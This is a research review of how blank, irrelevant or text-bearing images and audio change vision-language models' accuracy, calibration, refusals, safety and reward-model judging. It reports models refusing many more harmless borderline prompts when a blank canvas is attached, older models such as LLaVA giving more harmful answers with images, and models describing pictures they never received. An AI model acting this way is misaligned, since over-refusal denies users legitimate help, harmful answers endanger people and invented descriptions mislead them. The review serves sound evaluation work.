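*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) compares actually blurring the images with removing them, using the same 42,078 questions from 12 visual benchmarks. The strongest blur made the outlines of objects unrecognizable. Accuracy is in percent.

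| Model | Original image | Strongest blur | No image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 65.0 | 37.2 | 34.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.1 | 34.1 | 37.8 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 54.7 | 34.8 | 34.2 |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B did 3.7 points worse with a blurred image than with no image, which suggests that blurring does more than remove information. The model may have drawn wrong conclusions from the blurred shapes, or the presence of an image may have changed how it answered. Testing with a blank image would help separate these explanations, since it contains no shapes to misread.

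A model's baseline accuracy without an image can also depend on whether the prompt says that the image is missing. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, silently removed the images from six visual benchmarks and tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their original accuracy, often while describing details of pictures they had never received. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that there was no image and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell markedly.

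The 70% to 80% figure also includes lucky guesses. On a test with four options per question, random guessing scores 25%, which is 42% of the accuracy of a model that scores 60% with images. But clues in the text also contribute a lot. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays, and it outscored frontier models and radiologists on held-out questions from the same benchmark.

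How accurate models are without images depends mostly on the benchmark. In *MMGist* (2026), five recent models, including GPT-5-Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, averaged 66.7% without images on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU. By contrast, *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) describes a benchmark on which open models could answer almost nothing without the images. A small drop in accuracy when images are removed can therefore mean that the questions were easy to answer from text, rather than that the model ignores images.

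*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) tested five newer frontier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 4,751 visual questions without the image. For 46% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly. This measure is lenient, because at least one of five random guessers would be correct on 76% of four-option questions. The average benefit of the image ranged from 1.2 points on a set of medical questions to 77.3 points on questions about scanned documents.

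None of these frontier tests attached a blank image to a question that needs no image, so they don't measure the attachment effect. The newest models for which Cai and colleagues report blank-canvas results are the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL. Both scored slightly higher with a blank canvas than with random pixels, but they did not report testing either model without an image. The attachment effect is therefore unknown for these models, as it is for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

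### When the image contains the question

Putting a question's text into an image is a different test, because the model has to read the image to answer. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, compared seven models on questions given as ordinary text and as black text on a white image. They also tried having the model transcribe the image and then answer its own transcription as a new text question. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, in percent.

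| Model | Text | Image | Transcribed, then answered as text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6 | 30.7 | 94.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.0 | 42.5 | 87.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.3 | 95.3 | 94.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.8 | 96.5 | 68.2 |
| Pixtral-12B | 3.8 | 8.1 | 55.1 |

Qwen3-VL-8B scored 63 points lower when the question was in an image. It could evidently read the questions, because its transcriptions were good enough to recover all 63 points. The main difference was the length of its responses, which averaged 618 characters for text questions and 32 for questions in images. In one example, it worked through a hiking problem correctly when the problem was text, but gave only a wrong number when the problem was in an image.

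Sun and colleagues also sorted 4,195 errors by type. Calculation errors made up 11.1% of errors on text and 16.7% on images, while the shares for wrong facts and faulty reasoning hardly changed. This fits with the models skipping steps in their working. The researchers say their evidence is not fully causal, and other differences between text and images could also contribute.

Pixtral's results suggest that the prompt is part of the problem. Pixtral scored 3.8% on the original text but 55.1% on its own transcriptions of the same questions, which can't have been more accurate than the original. Under the standard prompt, models had to put only the final answer between two markers. Some models may have taken this as an instruction not to show any working, and small changes in wording or layout may have changed how they interpreted it. GPT-5.2, by contrast, answered 96.5% of questions correctly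 from images, so it could clearly read them, but scored only 68.2% with the two-step method.

The font also changed accuracy by up to 47 points, and imitation handwriting lowered it the most. On questions about research papers, most models did better with images of the original pages than with extracted text. A large drop in accuracy on artificial images of text therefore doesn't mean that a model will struggle with real documents.

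The image in these experiments contains the question itself, so they don't measure the effect of attaching a blank or irrelevant image. They do suggest that a blank image might change how much a model reasons, and GLM-5.2 also tended to skip its reasoning when images were present. If a blank image shortens a model's reasoning, the harm should be greatest on mathematics and other multi-step problems, and smaller on questions that need only a fact. Testers can easily check for shorter reasoning by recording the length of each response with and without the blank image.

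### Instructions, majority voting and retraining

Software that can identify an irrelevant attachment can leave it out. This completely removes the attachment's effect, although any effect of training remains. Other remedies are for systems that can't determine in advance whether an image or sound is relevant.

Asking the model to ignore irrelevant input is simple but doesn't work reliably. Li and colleagues added a sentence telling models to focus on whichever text or audio contained useful information. For Qwen2.5-Omni-3B on GSM8K, the influence rate with silence rose slightly, from 10.2% to 10.5%. For Phi-4-Multimodal on ARC-Challenge, it fell from 15.7% to 11.0%, but accuracy with silence stayed at about 76%.

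Cai and colleagues tried a longer prompt that asked the model to consider what was in the image, what the question was and whether anything was misleading. This lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's OpenBookQA score from 85.9% to 77.8% with random pixels, and from 77.5% to 68.8% with an unrelated photograph. The result is weak evidence against step-by-step reasoning in general, because the prompt's first step directed the model's attention to the irrelevant image.

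The researchers also tested R1-OneVision-7B, a version of the same model with extra training in reasoning. Their results on text questions only partly support their conclusion that reasoning doesn't solve the problem. Replacing random pixels with a photograph lowered the reasoning model's score by 3.6 points, compared with 8.4 for the ordinary model. But the reasoning model had started lower, so both scored about 77.5% with the photograph.

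Majority voting reduces random changes more effectively but requires generating more answers. Li and colleagues had each model answer every question eight times, with some randomness, and took the most common answer. With silence attached, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B's influence rate on GSM8K fell from 10.2% to 4.3%, and its accuracy rose from 79.2% to 85.3%.

Voting can't remove a consistent bias, because if a model usually gives the same wrong answer, that answer will win the vote. Phi-4-Multimodal's results on ARC-Challenge show this.

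| Audio attached | Accuracy, single answer | Accuracy, majority of eight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.8% | 83.7% |
| Silence | 76.3% | 79.6% |
| Noise | 74.4% | 77.4% |
| Everyday sounds | 75.4% | 76.2% |

Voting raised every score, but it helped most when there was no audio. The loss from everyday sounds grew from 3.4 points to 7.5, and the loss from silence from 2.6 to 4.1. Voting should shrink gaps caused only by random variation, so this growth suggests that audio consistently pushes this model towards wrong answers on some science questions. The gap did not widen for Qwen2.5-Omni-3B on GSM8K, where text alone and silence differed by 0.2 points after voting.

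The most successful remedy is further training on examples with irrelevant inputs. Cai and colleagues combined three methods. They first trained models to give the correct answer to a text question whether it came with random pixels, a blank canvas or an unrelated photograph. They then made small changes to the image tokens, chosen to cause as much error as possible, and trained the model to answer correctly anyway. Finally, they added a consistency penalty, which grows when the model assigns different probabilities to the same answer with two different irrelevant images:

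total loss = answer loss + loss on the altered tokens + *λ* × consistency penalty

*λ* is the weight of the consistency penalty. The table shows Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy (%) with unrelated screenshots as the researchers added each method. None of the training examples contained screenshots.

| Training | OpenBookQA | MMLU | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3 | 57.0 | 79.6 |
| Examples with irrelevant inputs | 85.8 | 63.7 | 80.2 |
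| Plus altered image tokens | 91.5 | 69.7 | 81.2 |
| Plus consistency penalty | 90.7 | 69.7 | 82.6 |

The large gains on OpenBookQA and MMLU are partly due to the training data, which included questions from both. ARC-Challenge is a fairer test because neither its questions nor the screenshots appeared in training. On ARC-Challenge, the full method narrowed the gap between random pixels and screenshots from 6.0 points to 1.5. The score with screenshots rose by about 3 points, while the score with random pixels fell from 85.6% to 84.1%.

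This kind of training also changes the backbone's weights, so it could reduce the attachment effect but cause a new training effect. Cai and colleagues checked that their models still did well on visual questions, but their text tests were all multiple choice. They did not measure strict instruction following, the skill that image training damaged most.

Sun and colleagues used a related method for questions inside images. They collected a model's own correct solutions to text questions, then trained the model to produce the same solutions when given the questions as images. This raised Qwen3-VL-8B's GSM8K score on images from 30.7% to 92.7%, and its score on text rose slightly, from 93.6% to 94.1%. Keeping incorrect solutions in the training data made little difference, which suggests that the training helped mainly by getting the model to write out its reasoning. The same approach could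 teach a model to reason normally when a blank image accompanies a text question, but the study did not test this.

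## Confidence and refusal when an uninformative image is attached

Attaching a blank image can make a model more confident in its wrong answers, or make it refuse requests it would otherwise have answered, even when its accuracy doesn't change. There is little direct evidence on confidence, and studies of how image training affects confidence more broadly conflict. The evidence on refusal is much stronger. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that a blank canvas made some current models refuse harmless requests far more often, had no clear effect on others, and made two older models answer harmful requests more often.

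### Expected calibration error

A model's confidence in an answer is usually the probability it assigns to that answer, although some researchers ask the model to state a number. The standard measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, researchers sort the answers into *M* bins by confidence, often ten, and average the gap between accuracy and confidence across the bins:

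ECE = Σ (*N*ₘ / *N*) × |*acc*ₘ − *conf*ₘ|

*N* is the total number of answers, *N*ₘ is the number in bin *m*, and *acc*ₘ and *conf*ₘ are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. An ECE of zero means average confidence matches accuracy in every bin.

Suppose a text-only model and its multimodal version answer the same 100 questions with equal confidence, but the multimodal version is less accurate.

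| Confidence | Answers | Correct, text-only model | Correct, multimodal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 54 (90%) | 48 (80%) |
| 60% | 40 | 24 (60%) | 16 (40%) |
| All | 100 | 78 | 64 |

The text-only model has an ECE of zero. The multimodal model's ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.14. If a system accepts answers with 90% confidence and sends the rest to a person, it accepts 12 wrong answers from the multimodal model instead of 6 from the text-only model, and the increase can't be detected from the confidence scores.

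Expected calibration error (ECE) also depends on how hard the questions are. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B was about 99.9% confident in every answer on two sets of questions about images. Its ECE was 0.087 on the set where it got 91.1% right and 0.443 on the set where it got 55.6% right. Its confidence scores were useless for spotting errors on both sets. A comparison of two models should therefore use the same questions for both and report accuracy and average confidence alongside ECE.

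### Calibration before and after image training

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Uncertainty*, compared four multimodal models with related text-only models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, ARC, OpenBookQA, CommonsenseQA and RACE. The multimodal model had lower expected calibration error (ECE) in 13 of the 20 comparisons and higher in 7. They concluded that image training does not significantly worsen calibration on text. The table averages their figures over the five tests.

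| Text-only model | Multimodal model | Average ECE, text-only | Average ECE, multimodal | Tests on which ECE fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.086 | 0.102 | 3 of 5 |
| Vicuna-13B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.107 | 0.147 | 1 of 5 |
| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | LLaVA based on LLaMA 2 | 0.129 | 0.101 | 5 of 5 |
| Qwen-7B | Qwen-VL-Chat | 0.100 | 0.078 | 4 of 5 |

There was no overall trend, but the pairs differed. The model based on LLaMA 2 improved on every test, while LLaVA-1.5-13B got worse on four of the five. On OpenBookQA, LLaVA-1.5-13B answered more questions correctly than Vicuna (66.8% against 62.0%), but its average confidence was much higher (84.0% against 68.4%), so it was more overconfident. Qwen-VL-Chat scored 19 points lower than Qwen-7B on ARC, but its confidence was about 20 points lower too, so its ECE hardly changed. Chen and colleagues tested random subsets of the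 questions, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

Kim and colleagues found a much larger increase in calibration error in one of the same pairs. On a pooled set of MMLU and ARC questions, ECE was 0.20 for Vicuna-7B and 0.42 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The gap shrank but did not disappear when they estimated confidence in other ways. With semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of repeated answers varies, the errors were 0.07 and 0.12.

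The two studies disagree about accuracy as well as calibration. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 42.1% on MMLU and 78.5% on ARC, ahead of Vicuna on both. Any average of those two scores would be at least 42.1%, but Kim and colleagues measured 39.8%. The most likely explanation is that the teams worded or scored the questions differently. LLaVA's results on other tasks also suggest a problem with the form of its answers. Kim and colleagues recorded scores of 32.5% and 34% on two tasks with two possible answers. A model that had only lost knowledge would score about 50% by guessing, so LLaVA probably had a strong preference for one of the labels.

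Kim and colleagues also found a higher expected calibration error for Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct (0.078) than for Qwen2.5-7B (0.034). But only the vision-language model had instruction training, which can cause overconfidence even without images. The two studies show that a multimodal model can be badly calibrated on text, but not that image training usually makes calibration worse.

Developers can often reduce overconfidence with little computation by using temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores for the possible answers by a constant before turning them into probabilities. A constant above 1 brings the probabilities closer together without changing which answer comes first, so accuracy stays the same. Kim and colleagues chose the constant using 500 held-out questions, and LLaVA's ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.095. Developers who apply this correction to questions without images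 would still need to check that it works when a blank image is attached.

### Calibration with an image attached

Kim and colleagues ran the most direct test of how attaching an image affects calibration. Blank images and other meaningless substitutes did not reliably improve LLaVA's expected calibration error (ECE). Images generated to illustrate each question helped slightly, lowering ECE from 0.42 to 0.40 and raising accuracy by 0.3 points. This is weak evidence about current models, because LLaVA was already badly calibrated without an image.

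A small trained module that reads the question and fills the image slot with vectors worked far better. It lowered ECE to 0.037 and raised accuracy from 39.8% to 62.2%, without changing the backbone. Kim and colleagues attribute the gain to the module supplying the visual signal that LLaVA expects. However, they trained it on 2,000 questions from the same kinds of test, and LLaVA's accuracy with it was well above Vicuna's 53.9%. The training may have improved LLaVA's ability to answer such questions, which none of the untrained substitutes could do. Training a fixed set of vectors, the same for every question, would help separate these explanations.

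Other studies have measured confidence with images that matter to the question. *Seeing Is Not Sharing* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B on 13,077 yes-or-no questions about what two people in a dialogue have in common, with and without their maps. Adding both maps lowered the overall calibration error (ECE) from 0.249 to 0.174. The error fell from 0.263 to 0.094 on questions whose correct answer was "yes" but rose from 0.235 to 0.403 on those whose correct answer was "no". The overall figure doesn't show this large increase in misplaced confidence, and the same could happen with a blank image.

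Nam, Fensore and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models*, removed mammograms from questions that can't be answered without them, or replaced them with blank gray images or unrelated photographs. They asked four open models to state a confidence for each option, including "none of the above", which was the right choice once the mammogram was gone. The models' stated confidence in their chosen answers generally stayed between 90 and 100.

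The models differed more in how often they chose "none of the above". On questions about the standard category for a mammogram, InternVL3-8B chose that option for 14% of real mammograms and 91% of invalid inputs. MedGemma-4B never chose it for either. Qwen2-VL-7B chose it for 92% of invalid inputs but also for 63% of real mammograms, so much of its apparent caution was a tendency to choose that option whatever the input. For the same reason, refusal rates with a blank image mean little without the rates for the same requests sent without an image.

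### How an irrelevant input shifts the line between yes and no

An irrelevant input can change a model's answer by moving the point at which it switches from "no" to "yes". Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured this in *When Irrelevant Text Matters* by adding unrelated passages, mostly from Wikipedia, to yes-or-no questions about images. Their setup is the reverse of adding a blank image to a text question, but it shows how such a shift can work.

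Their measure is the decision margin, the difference between the log-probabilities of the two answers:

*m* = log P(yes) − log P(no)

A positive margin means that the model favors "yes", and a larger one means that it does so more strongly. Wang and colleagues found that a straight line predicts the margin with the passage (*m*₁) quite well from the margin without it (*m*₀):

*m*₁ ≈ *a* × *m*₀ + *b*

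For LLaVA-1.5-7B on the POPE object test, *a* was 0.55 and *b* was −1.05. The line explained 90% of the variation in the new margins. These values have the following effects if we count only the probability given to the two answers.

| Margin without the passage | Probability of "yes" | Margin with the passage | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 95% | 0.60 | 65% |
| 1.91 | 87% | 0.00 | 50% |
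| 1.00 | 73% | −0.50 | 38% |
| −1.00 | 27% | −1.60 | 17% |

The irrelevant passage shrinks the margin and pushes it towards "no". The model now answers "yes" only if the original margin was at least −*b* / *a* = 1.91, so it answers "no" to a question where it had given "yes" a probability of 73%. Answers flipped most often on questions with small original margins, as this account predicts. Shrinking the margins could lower the ECE of an overconfident model while making its answers worse.

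The shift towards "no" was common but not universal. On MME, a broader visual test, Qwen2-VL-2B's share of "yes" answers fell by 16.8 percentage points, while on GQA, another set of visual questions, LLaVA's rose by 2.3 points. A plain passage flipped 4.3% of Qwen2-VL-7B's answers on MME, but the same kind of passage flipped 42% when a sentence introduced it as a caption possibly related to the image.

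Wang and colleagues suggest that competition for attention produces the straight line. Suppose the original input keeps a share *λ* of the attention and the passage takes the rest. If the passage alone would produce a margin *k*, then as a first approximation

*m*₁ ≈ *λ* × *m*₀ + (1 − *λ*) × *k*

so *a* = *λ* and *b* = (1 − *λ*) × *k*. For LLaVA on POPE, this gives *k* = −1.05 / 0.45, or about −2.3, a clear lean towards "no". Image tokens compete for attention too, so a blank image could have a similar effect on a text question. The derivation ignores any other changes that the added tokens cause, however, and it needs a direct test with blank images. If a blank image moves the line between answering and refusing in the same way, it should mostly affect requests that are already close to that line.

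### Refusals with and without a blank canvas

Zhang and colleagues' results fit this prediction. They sent each request to a model twice, once alone and once with a blank canvas attached. The text was identical both times, and every request in a test came with the same image file, so the image carried no information about any particular request. Each model received 100 harmless prompts at each of three levels of sensitivity. The neutral prompts were ordinary instructions. The borderline prompts, from the OR-Bench benchmark, sound harmful but are not. The third set contains harmless requests matched by topic to harmful ones. GPT-5 mini judged whether each response was a refusal. The table shows refusal rates without and with the canvas.

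| Model | Neutral | Borderline | Topic-matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% → 2% | 12% → 63% | 3% → 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2% → 2% | 12% → 46% | 4% → 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% → 14% | 11% → 34% | 11% → 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% → 2% | 16% → 13% | 11% → 18% |

Three of the four models refused many more borderline prompts when the canvas was attached. Refusals of neutral prompts stayed near zero in three of the four, with or without the canvas. A test that used only neutral prompts would therefore have missed most of the effect.

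The first 100 borderline prompts covered only deception and harassment, because the benchmark file lists prompts by category. Zhang and colleagues then tested the three models that had reacted on 300 prompts, 30 from each of ten categories. Refusals rose by 52.3 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 36.3 for GPT-4o mini and 34.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. They rose in every category for every model, and 26 of the 30 increases remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. Claude's refusals of harmless prompts rose by 80 points in the deception category, from 6.7% to 86.7%, and by 20 points in the "unethical" category.

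In the 300-prompt test, Claude began refusing 158 prompts and stopped refusing 1. Random variation between runs can't explain a split that uneven, though it could account for some of the evenly split changes in Li and colleagues' tests with silence.

### Length, color, size and wording

A canvas makes the input longer, and the added length alone might have made the models refuse more. Zhang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model they ran themselves. They compared canvases of three sizes with harmless filler text of almost the same length in tokens. With neither a canvas nor filler text, the model refused 54% of the borderline prompts.

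| Added tokens | Refusals with filler text | Refusals with a blank canvas |
|---|---|---|
| About 64 | 47% | 73% |
| About 260 | 50% | 76% |
| About 2,310 | 54% | 86% |

Length alone doesn't explain the effect in this model. Larger canvases caused more refusals, whether they were white, gray or black. Color made little difference to Qwen3-VL-8B, but it mattered for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The next table shows the rise in refusals, in percentage points, compared with the same borderline prompts without an image.

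| Attached image | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White square | +31 | +23 | +38 | −5 |
| Black square | +27 | +45 | not tested | +1 |
| Line drawing of a rabbit | +31 | +53 | not tested | +9 |
| Typed caption about a mountain landscape | +30 | +57 | +60 | +8 |

Flash-Lite refused 22 more prompts with a black square than with a white one of the same size, and it refused no prompt only with the white square. All the images had about the same effect on GPT-4o mini. None of the changes for Gemini 2.5 Flash was statistically significant. The increase for Claude was 38 points in this test but 51 in the first, so a single number can't describe the effect of a blank image on a model.

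Attaching an uninformative image increased Qwen3-VL-8B's refusals more than mentioning an image in the text did. The model refused 51% of the prompts with neither, 59% when a system message mentioned an image, 81% when an image was attached, and 79% with both. When the system message already mentioned an image, attaching one made the model refuse 20 more prompts, and it still refused all those it had refused before.

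An instruction to disregard the image lowered refusals only a little for three models. With the canvas attached, refusals fell from 64% to 52% for Claude, from 43% to 36% for GPT-4o mini and from 34% to 28% for Flash-Lite. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the instruction raised refusals from 14% to 47%.

Zhang and colleagues then gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the borderline prompts with no image, and it refused 14% of them. Adding a system message that said only to respond to the text raised this to 24%. Also saying that any attached file was a meaningless placeholder raised it to 40%, and replacing the word "file" with "image" made no difference. Telling a model about an attachment can therefore change its refusals even when nothing is attached, so a tester who adds such an instruction also needs to run it without an image.

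### Serving route and the judge

Companies sometimes put moderation software around a model, and that software might have caused the refusals. To check this, Zhang and colleagues ran Gemma 3 12B both on their own computers and through a commercial host. The canvas raised refusals by 7 points in both cases, but the check is limited because this effect is small. Qwen3-VL-8B provides better evidence, with rises of 32, 28 and 29 points in three runs on the team's own computers without moderation software. Such software is therefore not necessary for a large effect, though it could still contribute to the effect in the hosted models.

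The automated judge could also have been biased toward one condition, for example by counting extra warnings as refusals. When Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the same stored responses from the 300-prompt test, the increases for the three models were 57.0, 34.0 and 34.7 points. Zhang and colleagues also compared GPT-5 mini's judgments with human labels from one of their earlier experiments, with and without images. GPT-5 mini overcounted refusals by 4.1 points for text and 7.8 for images, a difference of 3.8 points with a margin of error from −8.3 to 15.9. Judge bias could therefore explain a large part of a 23-point increase, but a much smaller part of a 50-point increase.

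### Models with no effect or the opposite effect

The next table adds the open models and shows how often each model gave a harmful answer to a harmful request. The middle column shows the change in the refusal rate for borderline harmless prompts, in percentage points.

| Model | Change in harmless refusals | Harmful answers, no image → blank canvas |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +51 | 18% → 0% |
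| GPT-4o mini | +34 | 6% → 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | +23 | 11% → 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −3 | 14% → 13% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +29 | 2% → 1% |
| InternVL3-8B | +7 | 5% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −1 | 4% → 7% |
| Pixtral-12B | −2 | 48% → 81% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | −8 | 37% → 76% |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B showed no statistically clear change on either measure. Pixtral and LLaVA became much less safe with the canvas attached. LLaVA gave harmful answers to 39 requests that it had not answered harmfully without the canvas, and no request changed in the other direction. Both models sometimes dropped the opening warning they had given without the canvas and went straight to an answer.

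The canvas reduced harmful answers from Claude and Flash-Lite, so some of the extra refusals were warranted. Qwen3-VL-8B gave almost no harmful answers even without the canvas, so Zhang and colleagues tried four other sets of harmful requests, written in different ways, that the model answered more often. With the canvas, harmful answers fell from 17% to 7% on one set and from 52% to 40% on another. The changes on the other two, from 51% to 46% and from 63% to 73%, could be due to chance.

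Nobody has found a simple rule that predicts which models react. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, which are only one generation apart, differed by nearly 30 points. They have different image encoders, training data and safety training, so the comparison doesn't show which change was responsible. A result for one model therefore can't replace a test of another, even the next release from the same developer.

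### Whether an attachment could be a reasonable warning sign

Extra caution could make sense if people attach images more often to dangerous requests than to harmless ones. Someone might put the harmful part of a request in the image, where a check of the text would miss it. Zhang and colleagues can't measure how often this happens in real use, and they don't rule it out. They argue that a reasonable rule for caution would treat all uninformative images alike, whereas the models' reactions depend on details such as color and size.

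This argument works well against Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's behavior but mostly not against GPT-4o mini's, because GPT-4o mini's refusals varied by only 8 points across ten images. Uneven reactions also don't rule out a real connection between images and danger, because a model could have learned that connection imprecisely. A simpler objection is that any danger would come from an image's content, and a blank image has none, so even a model with good reason to be cautious about images in general should drop that caution once it has processed a blank one.

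The trade can be worked out for a given share of harmful requests. Suppose Claude receives 1,000 sensitive-sounding requests with a blank canvas and 10% of them are harmful. At the measured rates, the canvas causes about 459 extra refusals among the 900 harmless requests and prevents 18 harmful answers among the other 100. The trade is worthwhile only if one harmful answer is at least 26 times as bad as one unnecessary refusal. In general, with a harmful share *π*, the break-even ratio is

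(1 − *π*) / *π* × (rise in harmless refusals / fall in harmful answers)

If only 1% of the requests are harmful, the ratio for Claude rises to about 280. Zhang and colleagues point out that real traffic is overwhelmingly harmless, which would make the trade look very bad. But Claude's refusals of neutral prompts didn't rise at all, so what matters is the harmful share of sensitive-sounding requests, which could be much higher than the harmful share of all traffic. If half of the sensitive-sounding requests are harmful, the ratio is below 3, which many people would accept. The harmless prompts also come from the hard part of a benchmark that measures unnecessary refusals, so the image may cause fewer refusals of ordinary questions on the same subjects.

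Even if the trade-off is acceptable for some uses, attaching a blank image is a poor way to make a model more cautious. A developer can instead change the model's safety training or instructions and measure the result, so that its caution doesn't depend on whether a user's software attaches one.

### Why images made older models less safe

Earlier research found mainly the opposite problem. *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) tested three VLMs built on Vicuna with 1,110 harmful requests, accompanied by harmless images that the models did not need to answer them. The table shows the percentage of responses that an automated judge rated unsafe.

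| Model | Text only | Original image | Blank image | Image with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1.9 | 61.5 | 56.9 | 57.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.7 | 31.8 | 38.5 | 32.9 |
| ShareGPT4V | 4.1 | 57.1 | 52.4 | 55.3 |

The models behaved safely on text alone, so the loss of safety comes mainly from attaching an image rather than from image training. A blank image reduced safety about as much as a real one.

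Liu and colleagues trace the problem to a shift in the models' internal representations, the vectors that pass between layers. They took the vector for the last input token, which should reflect the whole request, and projected it onto two dimensions. Requests with and without images formed clearly separate groups. They argue that the backbone learned to refuse harmful requests when its vectors were in the text-only region, and that this behavior carries over poorly when an image moves the vectors to a different region.

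Separate groups are weak evidence by themselves, because a model's vectors would be expected to differ when the inputs do. An attempt to reverse the shift is more informative. Liu and colleagues estimated the shift by comparing the vector for a request alone (*h*ₜ) with the vector for the same request and a meaningless image (*h*ᵦ). They then moved the vector for the real input (*h*) back in the opposite direction:

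corrected vector = *h* + *α* × (*h*ₜ − *h*ᵦ)

Here *α* sets the strength of the correction. With the shift calculated separately for each request, LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe responses fell from 61.5% to 3.2% with the original images and from 56.9% to 1.2% with blank ones. The result for the original images is better evidence that the shift matters, because when the input image is itself the meaningless one, *h* equals *h*ᵦ and the correction at full strength restores the text-only vector.

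Scores on two general visual tests fell by about 2 points with this correction. Those tests don't measure whether the model also began to refuse harmless requests that sound sensitive, a side effect that Zhang and colleagues later measured in other models.

Both studies found that a blank image made LLaVA-1.5-7B much less safe, though their rates differ because they used different requests and judges. The contrast with Claude and Qwen3-VL-8B therefore reflects a difference between models. One possible explanation is that safety training with images taught some newer models to treat any image as a reason for caution. Such training can have a strong effect. Liu and colleagues report that one safety dataset with images cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe responses with blank images to zero. But nobody has shown that this is what happened in the newer models.

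Qwen3-VL-8B would be a good model to test, because its weights are public. It refuses about 82% of borderline harmless prompts with a canvas attached and 53% without one. If a similar shift in its vectors causes the extra refusals, applying the correction should lower the rate with a canvas towards 53%.

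## Multimodal judges and reward models on text and on image tasks

Developers also use multimodal models to grade other models' answers. A loss of text ability can do more harm in a grader, because its grades may shape another model's training. The most direct evidence suggests that a vision-language model judges text worse than a similar text-only model, although the choice of training examples also has a large effect. We can so far only infer from other tasks whether adding a blank image changes how a model grades text.

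### Pairwise judging and the reward-model loss

In pairwise judging, a model receives a question and two answers and picks the better answer. Its accuracy is the share of pairs on which it agrees with a trusted label, usually a person's preference, so random guessing scores about 50%. Some judges write their verdict, often after some reasoning. The simplest reward models give each answer a number, and the answer with the higher number is treated as the better one.

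To make such a reward model, developers replace the part of a language model that predicts the next word with a small "reward head" that outputs one number. They then train it on pairs in which one answer was preferred (chosen) and the other was not (rejected), using the loss

loss = −log *σ*(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)), where *σ*(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᶻ)

The *σ* term is the model's probability that the chosen answer is better. If the chosen answer scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, that probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 5 to the score of every answer to a question would not change it.

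Two text-only benchmarks are common in this research. RewardBench covers chat, safety and reasoning, and some of its chat questions are deliberately tricky. RM-Bench covers chat, mathematics, code and safety. In its hardest pairs of answers, the worse answer has the more attractive style.

### Text-only and multimodal backbones

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *BaseReward*, a study of how to build multimodal reward models. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and two text-only models, one from the Qwen2.5 family and one from the Qwen3 family, on the same four sets of text preferences. Both text-only models did better than Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the two text benchmarks. The Qwen2.5 result is more informative, because Qwen3 is a newer generation and might be a better judge anyway.

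Wrongly formatted answers may explain some of the text losses in released VLMs, but they can't explain this result, because a reward model of this kind doesn't write anything. Either Qwen2.5-VL had become worse at telling good text from bad, or it learned less from the same preferences. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of images, since Qwen2.5-VL's developers changed more than the type of input.

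The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the four text sets plus three sets of preferences about images. Adding the image data made the training set about five times as large but did not improve the model's scores on either text benchmark.

To see how much the training data matters, they trained the same VLM separately on each of 11 datasets. The table shows percent accuracy for some of these and for the full mixture of seven.

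| Training preferences | Type | Pairs | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMPR | Images | 2 million | 69.9 | 59.4 |
| RLAIF-V | Images | 83,000 | 71.4 | 62.7 |
| R1-Reward | Images | 200,000 | 76.6 | 65.8 |
| SHP | Text | 348,000 | 66.4 | 57.1 |
| Tulu-3 | Text | 65,000 | 79.9 | 62.6 |
| Olmo-2 | Text | 378,000 | 81.6 | 68.8 |
| Ultra-Hard | Text | 63,000 | 84.0 | 69.8 |
| Seven sets together | Both | 2.8 million | 80.9 | 68.7 |

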